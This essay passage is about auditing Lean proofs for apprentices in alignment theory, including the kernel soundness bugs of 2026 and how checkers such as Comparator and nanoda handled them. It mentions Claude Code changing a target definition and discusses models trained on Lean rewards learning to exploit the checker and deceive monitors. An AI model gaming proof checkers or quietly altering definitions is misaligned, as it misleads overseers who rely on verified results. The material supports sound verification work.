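Comparator also lets a target file leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in, and the Manifund proposal calls for this in some entries. This is easy to abuse. Reservoir gives the example of a target that leaves a statement blank and requires a proof that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The solver is meant to fill in "true" or "false", but it can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. An apprentice who asked for a condition equivalent to an agent being safe could likewise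 get back "the agent is safe", so someone has to read every definition the solver supplies.

Comparator takes some work to install, and its sandbox runs on Linux. A simpler tool, `lean4checker`, rechecks the compiled proofs with the kernel and can catch theorems added without a proper check. But it doesn't compare the solution with a target file, and a determined attacker can get around it.

Jason Rute argued on the Lean community's chat forum in 2025 that a checking tool shouldn't rely on `#print axioms`, because that command is part of the user interface and may have bugs. Comparator checks the axioms itself. For an apprentice's handwritten file, though, `#print axioms` is probably good enough.

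### What a small kernel leaves to trust

A proof assistant is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Because the kernel makes the final check, a bug in a tactic doesn't make Lean unsound. For example, a bug in the tactic `grind` could make it treat two ways of writing the same value as different values. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), which lists the fix, reports that in one case this produced a proof the kernel rejected, so the user got an error message instead of a false theorem.

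People can therefore concentrate on checking the kernel, but a bug there is much more serious than one elsewhere, because if it lets someone prove a single contradiction, they can prove anything.

According to The Lean Language Reference, someone who has checked a proof with Comparator is still assuming that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, and that Comparator and its sandbox work. The kernel, Comparator and the sandbox also depend on an operating system and hardware that could have faults.

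Rechecking a proof with a second kernel reduces the risk of accepting an invalid proof because of a mistake in the first. Nanoda is an independent implementation of Lean's rules, written in Rust by Chris Bailey. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists 16 minutes for nanoda to recheck all of Mathlib, compared with 33.7 minutes for the official kernel.

Another checker, lean4lean, is less independent. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, it derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. Its main attraction is that Carneiro wrote it in Lean itself so that people could prove theorems about how it behaves. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, reports a proof that parts of it are correct.

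### The soundness bugs of summer 2026

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Malicious code running in the kernel's process could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) points out that such code already had more direct ways to do this, and that the bug didn't affect Comparator.

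The next bug did. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, who had earlier worked with Fallenstein on self-replacing systems, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. It says that repeating this procedure from any positive whole number eventually gives 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

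Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the error in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. While processing a complicated kind of data type, the kernel built a simplified version that left out part of the original, and it never checked the missing part. Ordinary Lean code wouldn't trigger this bug, because Lean checks that part before passing the definition to the kernel. Kumar's file used code that sent the definition to the kernel directly.

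Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could fool Comparator too.

The "disproof" also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which lacked the official kernel's bug but had an unrelated one that the file also exploited. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and the current version already had the fix. De Moura concluded that independent kernels still help, since the false proof had needed a separate bug in each, but that users must keep both up to date. Lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug because it had copied that part of the code.

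Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug had been discovered so recently, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both discoveries came at about the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed several more problems in the kernel. Most of the fixes were precautions or concerned bugs that didn't affect Comparator, but another soundness bug did affect people using Comparator without a second kernel.

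Another release on 21 August fixed three bugs that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes how different kernels coped with them:

- The official kernel's answer about whether two expressions were equal could depend on which expressions it had compared earlier. An OpenAI agent built two false proofs from this bug, and nanoda rejected both.
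- The official kernel could skip a check on certain badly formed expressions. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well, but the developers believe lean4lean doesn't have this bug.
- On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, a counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Nanoda was safe because it doesn't use the same underlying software.

Lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, but it seems to have avoided one that led nanoda to accept an invalid proof. So a third kernel can be useful even if it isn't fully independent. The counter bug also shows why the kernel's line count understates how much code has to work.

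The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (14 September 2026) covers the same three fixes and more defensive checks. It stresses that only deliberately constructed input triggers the three bugs, so they matter when checking proofs from an untrusted source.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits described a flaw outside the kernel. Lean normally computes a function's result from its definition, but a proof can instead use the answer from a faster compiled version. For one function that extracts part of a text, the two methods gave different answers. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains how the company used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines, with blue check marks beside it.

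The mentor's third check would have caught this, since `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom for the use of compiled code. The Lean Language Reference tells readers to look for `Lean.trustCompiler`, but the axiom in Trail of Bits' output had a different name, so questioning every axiom beyond the standard three is safer than looking for particular names. Comparator would also have rejected the proof under the settings above. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported it, and another contributor fixed the remaining mismatch five days later.

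### Students, AI systems and bugs

A student is very unlikely to trigger one of these kernel bugs by accident. The bugs required code that bypassed Lean's normal checks or input designed to exploit the bugs, and a proof about quantilizers needs neither. A mentor is much more likely to find a forgotten `sorry` or a changed definition. If the student wrote the file themselves, the mentor can reasonably stop after listing the axioms and checking that the statement and definitions still match the target.

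An AI system can try thousands of approaches and may have no reason to prefer an honest proof to a trick. The Collatz case and OpenAI's reports show that AI systems can help find kernel bugs. They don't show that AI systems will cheat unprompted, because Kumar published the "disproof" to make a point and OpenAI's reports came from what the developers call adversarial testing. Changing a definition, as Claude Code did for the Manifund author, takes far less ingenuity than finding a kernel bug.

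*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a $256 bet between its authors, Max and Thomas, about whether flawed AI-generated proofs will become a serious problem. They are betting on whether such a proof will pass Comparator within a year and then withstand at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean users before someone finds the flaw. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a misleading theorem statement.

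AI companies can train models by rewarding them whenever Lean accepts a proof. Max, who works on cybersecurity and formal methods, expects some models to learn to exploit Lean instead of writing valid proofs. He also worries that a model trained to deceive both Lean and the systems monitoring it would be good at deceiving people.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, expects AI systems to cheat too, but thinks experts will notice quickly. Code that interferes with Lean usually looks unusual, and experts can examine a suspicious proof in many ways. For example, writing the faulty definition from the Collatz "disproof" as ordinary Lean code immediately produces an error. According to the post, both Claude and anyone who reviewed Kumar's file could tell it was cheating.

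Thomas's argument is most convincing for short files, and he admits to worrying about small tricks in very large ones. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which no mentor could read. An apprentice's file is usually short enough to search for anything unusual. If a file about quantilizers contains code that changes how Lean reads theorems, the mentor should ask why it is there. If an AI system wrote any of the file, the mentor should also run Comparator with an up-to-date copy of nanoda.

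Switching to another proof assistant wouldn't remove the risk. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel*, a response to the Collatz case, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Lean's developers have responded by making the kernel stricter and supporting more independent checkers. Lean Kernel Arena publishes a test suite for people who write kernels and asks for more examples of proofs that a kernel should reject. The tests could help prevent old mistakes from returning, though they can't target bugs nobody has thought of.

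The developers also want ordinary users to run these checks routinely. Between September 2026 and February 2027, Lean FRO plans to ship Comparator with Lean and add a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it. A stricter option, `lake check --paranoid`, will use every kernel that comes with Lean. Until then, a mentor who accepts an important AI-written proof should record the versions of Lean and nanoda they used, and recheck the proof if someone later finds a bug in either.

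## Dividing the feedback between machine and mentor

Once a file has passed the audit, the mentor knows that the proof is valid and that the statement matches what the apprentice wrote in prose. The mentor still has to judge whether the theorem uses the right concepts and whether the apprentice should have spent time formalizing it.

### Dougherty's objection

Lean can check a proof at any hour, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote it. Lean also makes it hard to rely on an assumption without noticing, which was one of the original reasons for inventing formal proof. The M-Phi philosophy blog post *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013) quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who designed a formal language in 1879 partly to expose "every presupposition that tries to sneak in unnoticed".

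Even leading mathematicians can use this kind of help. In 2019, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze wrote a proof so complicated that he struggled to tell whether it was correct. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led a team that began formalizing it in Lean in late 2020 and confirmed it several months later. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026), the team also found a cleaner proof and refined some of Scholze's ideas.

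But Scholze's team started with a written proof. Quinn Dougherty, who has written about formal verification for AI safety, doubts that proof assistants will help people teach or make progress in agent foundations, the part of alignment theory that asks what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason. Someone had suggested formalizing the current proposals for solving alignment, including their implicit assumptions, as a teaching tool. Dougherty replied that most of the work in such a young field happens while the assumptions are still implicit. Formalization starts only after someone has stated them, and it takes them as given. Dougherty thought executable textbooks were fun but unlikely to teach the hard or important parts of alignment research.

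The quantilizer bound supports only part of this objection. The missing condition on costs showed that formalization can uncover an unstated assumption once there is a definition and a claim to prove. But the apprentice can't use Lean to judge whether the assumption is plausible, and Lean is little help to someone who doesn't yet know what to define.

The person who made the suggestion replied that a list of assumptions would be useful even if some were hard to justify. People could make a table with alignment proposals as rows and assumptions as columns, then try to replace the broadest assumptions with better-supported ones. This seems worth doing, but most of it can be done on paper. Lean would add a check that each list is complete, but only for proposals precise enough to have a proof.

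Stephanie Dick of Simon Fraser University told Quanta Magazine that she had found many cases where people's attention shifted from the mathematical problem to the behaviour of the system they were using. Larry, the student who sometimes just looked at the screen to see what to prove next, described something similar.

Aravind Asok of the University of Southern California pointed out that the mathematical literature contains many errors but is still "remarkably robust". This is less reassuring for alignment theory, because errors in mathematics tend to be found when other people use a result, and few people use most results about idealised agents.

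### Tao's three stages

Dougherty's doubts about teaching draw on Terence Tao's account of how people learn mathematics. Daly (2016), in *Computational Math and Terence Tao's three stages of mathematics*, quotes Tao's description of the stages in full:

1. In the pre-rigorous stage, students rely on examples and intuition. They learn calculus through slopes and areas.
2. In the rigorous stage, they learn to work precisely, for example by redoing calculus with ε and δ. This usually lasts from the later undergraduate years into the early graduate years.
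3. In the post-rigorous stage, they return to intuition, but can now turn an informal argument into a rigorous one whenever they need to.

Someone at the post-rigorous stage would probably reject the faulty quantilizer bound without opening Lean, and then look for the mistake. They would see that concentrating probability on fewer actions can also concentrate it on harmful ones, so nobody can guarantee that a quantilizer does less harm than the people it imitates.

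Dougherty thinks researchers in agent foundations care more about this kind of understanding than about formalizing every proof in Lean. A compiler will reject a file for a harmless typo as well as a serious one. Dougherty cites Tao's point that an experienced reader can tell the two apart.

Tao wants mathematicians to keep using rigour, though. In *On requests for career advice*, he writes that its purpose is to "destroy bad intuition while clarifying and elevating good intuition". He wants every informal argument to suggest a rigorous one, and vice versa. So an apprentice who is still learning to write complete proofs may gain a lot from Lean, while one who already writes them reliably needs more practice at guessing what is true and why.

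M-Phi describes intuition as a proponent who puts forward ideas and rigour as an opponent who looks for faults in them. Mathematicians learn with practice to play both parts. Lean can play the opponent for as long as the apprentice likes, but the apprentice still has to come up with ideas worth checking.

*A Tale of Two Rigours*, a LessWrong post about mathematics degrees, says that universities do little to teach students which ideas are worth pursuing. Courses train students to distrust every argument but rarely give them open questions. To learn this skill, they mostly have to work with a supervisor and hope that "something rubs off". If Lean does some of the checking, the mentor can use that time to discuss why a definition seems promising or what to try next.

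### When AI systems write the proofs

In March 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that formalizing a proof usually took months. Within three months, that was out of date for some kinds of work. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) describes a 21 June post by Tao about a project to formalize numerical estimates in number theory. AI systems were finishing almost every task he issued within hours, when shortly before, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks.

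AI systems can prove exact statements quickly, which weakens the objection that formalization takes too long, but also the case for making an apprentice do all of it by hand. Exact statements become more valuable, because someone still has to choose which ones to prove. The Manifund author draws this conclusion and recommends that people practise writing definitions and theorem statements without AI help.

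*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) makes a similar argument about overseeing AI systems. Miranda's colleagues noticed students who were sure they had found something but couldn't explain why. Miranda accepts that this is a problem but argues that with Lean, the students at least have to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions.

People who build such tools also expect the hard part to be getting the statements right. According to *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, progress will come mainly from better ways of working out what people want to prove and checking that they have written it down. One commenter on the post writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are human and hopefully random.

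Choosing good statements matters inside a proof too. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* describes an expert's review of a theorem in algebraic geometry that Claude Code had formalized. At one point, Claude Code should have proved that two quantities, A and B, are equal, but it proved only that if A is zero, then B is zero. That was enough for the theorem, and Lean accepted it, but nobody could reuse the lemma where A wasn't zero.

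These arguments don't fully answer Dougherty. Lean can help people practise writing exact statements, but deciding what a statement should be about is a different skill. In a July 2026 talk summarised in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao attributed much of AI's success in mathematics to the standard definitions that mathematicians have developed over centuries. Alignment theory has few standard definitions, so AI systems that do well in number theory may be less helpful in alignment theory.

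### A faithful definition of the wrong thing

Suppose an apprentice wants to prove theorems about agents and writes a Lean definition of an agent as a system whose preferences fit some utility function.

```lean
def IsAgent {O : Type} (prefers : O → O → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∃ U : O → ℝ, ∀ x y, prefers x y ↔ U y < U x
```

Here `O` is the set of possible outcomes, and `prefers x y` means that the system strictly prefers x to y. The definition passes the checks for faithfulness. A system that always prefers more money satisfies it, while one that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A doesn't, because U(A) would have to be greater than itself. Translating the Lean back into English gives the apprentice's sentence.

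Suppose an AI assistant can finish Anna's report tonight (A), finish it an hour later (A⁻), or finish Ben's report tonight (B). It prefers A to A⁻, but has no preference between B and either of them. If a utility function U represented these preferences, U(B) would have to be at least U(A), because otherwise the assistant would prefer A to B. By the same reasoning, U(A⁻) would have to be at least U(B). U(A⁻) would then be at least U(A), which contradicts the assistant's preference for A over A⁻. So no utility function fits these preferences, and this can be proved in Lean.

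```lean
theorem gap_excluded {O : Type} (prefers : O → O → Prop) (a a' b : O)
    (h1 : prefers a a') (h2 : ¬ prefers a b) (h3 : ¬ prefers b a') :
    ¬ IsAgent prefers := by
  rintro ⟨U, hU⟩
  rw [hU] at h1 h2 h3   -- U a' < U a, ¬ U b < U a, ¬ U a' < U b
  linarith
```

So the assistant isn't an agent under this definition, and no theorem about agents would apply to it. That is a mistake only if the apprentice wanted the word "agent" to cover the assistant.

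A common argument for assuming that a system has a utility function is that a clever opponent could exploit any system without one. A commenter on *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, which describes a month-long course in alignment theory, quotes a version in which any agent that reliably avoids trades leaving it strictly worse off must behave as if a utility function represented its preferences. The commenter disputes this and notes that Vanessa Kosoy also considers it a weak form of the argument.

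The assistant shows how the argument can fail. Someone might offer to swap A for B, then B for A⁻. The assistant has no objection to either swap alone, but together they would leave it worse off. It can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up, so after giving up A, it refuses A⁻.

In this sequence of trades, the assistant does behave as if B were at least as good as A and better than A⁻, which a utility function can represent. But if the assistant had started with B and never had A, it could have accepted A⁻, and no single utility function over the three outcomes fits both sequences. The apprentice's definition might be good enough to predict one negotiation, but a theorem about shutdown that uses it would not cover this assistant, even though the theorem is supposed to cover every capable AI system.

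Lean can prove that the definition excludes the assistant, but no checker can establish that the definition should have included it. Checking that automatically would require someone to write down exactly what "agent" ought to mean, and then the same question would arise about their definition. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* distinguishes between what someone wants, what they say they want, what someone else writes in Lean, and what they should have wanted if they had known better. The checks for faithfulness compare the Lean with the stated aim, so they can't show that the aim was wrong.

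In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair writes that researchers in the field are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. He compares the field to the theory of computation, where people could make progress just by thinking once they had a definition that captured what computers do.

In a long reply, a critic who doesn't work on AI safety suggests that computation may be unusually easy to define, and argues that mathematics gives an impression of certainty that people haven't earned until they show that their model fits the problem. People behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and the critic wants the theory to explain which. That requires looking at people and AI systems, and a more careful proof wouldn't help.

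### When a problem is ready

Mathematicians used calculus for about 150 years without exact definitions. They wrote those in the nineteenth century, after infinite sums and jagged curves had started to contradict their intuition. Quanta Magazine quotes David Hilbert's advice from 1905 that scientists should first find "comfortable spaces to wander around" and strengthen the foundations when they show signs of giving way.

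An apprentice can follow the same advice by formalizing when there is something specific to find out. A problem is probably ready if:

- **The definitions are stable.** The apprentice and the mentor can each classify five borderline cases without discussing them, and they mostly agree.
- **The statement is short.** The mentor can read it and every definition it uses in one sitting. The benefit is greatest when the proof is much longer than the statement.
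- **The background is already in Lean.** Mathlib is the first place to look, but there are smaller libraries too. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, describes one called ArtificialTheorems, which covers the convergence of stochastic gradient descent (a standard way of training AI models) and proper scoring rules, which reward people for giving honest probabilities.
- **There is a written proof, and someone doubts a step in it.** Scholze's theorem was a good candidate for this reason.

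A problem probably isn't ready to formalize in Lean if the apprentice responds to each counterexample by changing the definition, or if nobody can sketch a proof. It's also a bad sign if people accept that the conclusion follows but argue about whether the assumptions are realistic, because Lean can't settle that argument. If most of the work would be building general theory that Mathlib lacks, the apprentice will learn more about Lean than about alignment.

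Much of alignment theory isn't ready by these criteria. The Manifund author admits that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system. On such problems, the apprentice should spend the time working through examples and counterexamples with the mentor. Writing a candidate definition in Lean for an hour may still expose ambiguous wording, but the apprentice shouldn't go on to spend a month proving lemmas about it.

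The quantilizer bound isn't much longer than its definitions, so there is little reason to formalize it just to check it, but doing so is still a good exercise. It helps to decide before using Lean whether the goal is practice or verification.

### A two-week plan

The plan below is an untested suggestion. It assumes the apprentice has finished the Natural Number Game, written some small proofs in ordinary Lean, and chosen a result about as difficult as the quantilizer bound.

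Two weeks isn't long enough to also learn Lean from the beginning. Rado, a blogger working through Tao's analysis textbook with its Lean companion, took three months to finish two chapters, which construct the integers, rationals and reals.

| Day | Apprentice | Hours | Mentor | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the definitions, the claim and some borderline cases on paper | 4 | Discuss the borderline cases | 1 |
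| 2 | Search Mathlib and list what is missing | 4 | | |
| 3–4 | Write the target file, then prove one instance and one non-instance | 8 | Read the target file | 1 |
| 5–7 | Prove the main lemmas by hand, leaving routine ones to an AI system | 12 | | |
| 8 | Audit the file, then remove the assumptions one at a time | 4 | | |
| 9 | Write the proof on paper with the file closed | 4 | Read the paper proof | 1 |
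| 10 | Explain the result and revise the write-up | 4 | Ask the questions below | 1 |

That comes to 40 hours for the apprentice and four for the mentor. *What is the Iliad Intensive?* estimates that the course's 6.5 hours of learning a day are near the upper limit of how long most people can concentrate deeply. Working four hours a day leaves the apprentice time for reading and for fixing problems such as failed imports.

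The mentor should decide at the end of day 4 whether to continue. If the definitions are still changing, the apprentice should stop formalizing and spend the second week working on paper. The first 16 hours were still useful, because they showed that the concept needs more work. If the main lemma still has a `sorry` on day 7, the apprentice can use day 8 to write down exactly where the proof is stuck and bring the mentor that description instead of the audit.

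### What to ask after Lean accepts the file

The proof assistant checks whether each step follows, so the mentor's questions can be about the concepts and whether the apprentice understands them. Some of these questions come from *On requests for career advice*, where Tao encourages mathematicians to ask what happens if they delete a hypothesis and whether a weaker lemma would be enough.

- **Why this definition?** It isn't enough to answer that a paper used it or that it made the proof work. The apprentice should be able to name an alternative and a case where the two disagree, such as the assistant with no preference between A and B.
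- **Which assumption does the work?** The apprentice should say which one they would least expect to hold for a real AI system, and what remains of the theorem without it.
- **What would refute the reading?** The reading is whatever the apprentice wants people to conclude about real systems. If they claim that a utility function describes an AI assistant, they could offer it a series of choices. Suppose it has no settled preference between A and B, and a small improvement to A makes no difference. That would count against the claim. If the apprentice can't think of any behaviour that would, the claim may be too vague to be useful.
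- **Does the argument prove too much?** Tao advises suspicion when a problem solves itself almost effortlessly and it isn't clear why. The same method may also prove something known to be false, as the faulty quantilizer definition did.
- **Who would use this result, and for what?** In his 2026 talk, Tao said that a successful result is one other people value and want to use in their own work. He also suggested telling readers what the author tried and what didn't work.

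A mentor can ask these questions without knowing any Lean, but they need to know the subject. They should also be willing to say that a valid theorem isn't interesting. An apprentice who has spent two weeks on a proof may not want to hear that, so it's kinder to also ask on the first day who would use the result.

### Lean in alignment training

Lean doesn't seem to be a standard part of training in alignment theory. The Iliad Intensive would be a natural place for it, because the course is for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Its published list from April 2026 has modules on idealised agents, logical induction and debate, but none on Lean. The debate module covers proof checkers as part of the theory. Participants get mathematical exercises with solutions, and coding problems.

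The Fields Academy in Toronto teaches AI safety and Lean in separate courses. Its graduate course *Mathematics for AI Safety* has a week on safety guarantees that includes formal verification. Students can learn Lean in *Elements of Mathematical Formalization and Auto-Formalization with Lean*.

Some individuals combine them, as Irving did with debate. Besides the proposal to formalize AI safety mathematics, Manifund's *Formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp* is a request for money to build a Lean library for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Mentors in other programmes may also use Lean without listing it in a syllabus.

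No study appears to have tested whether Lean helps apprentices in alignment theory. The classroom studies are the closest evidence. The Iliad Intensive runs every second month, so its organisers could add a day of Lean for some cohorts and compare the definitions and proofs that participants in each cohort write afterwards. The cohorts would be small and might differ in other ways, but unlike the classroom studies, the comparison would involve people learning alignment theory and the mathematics they use.
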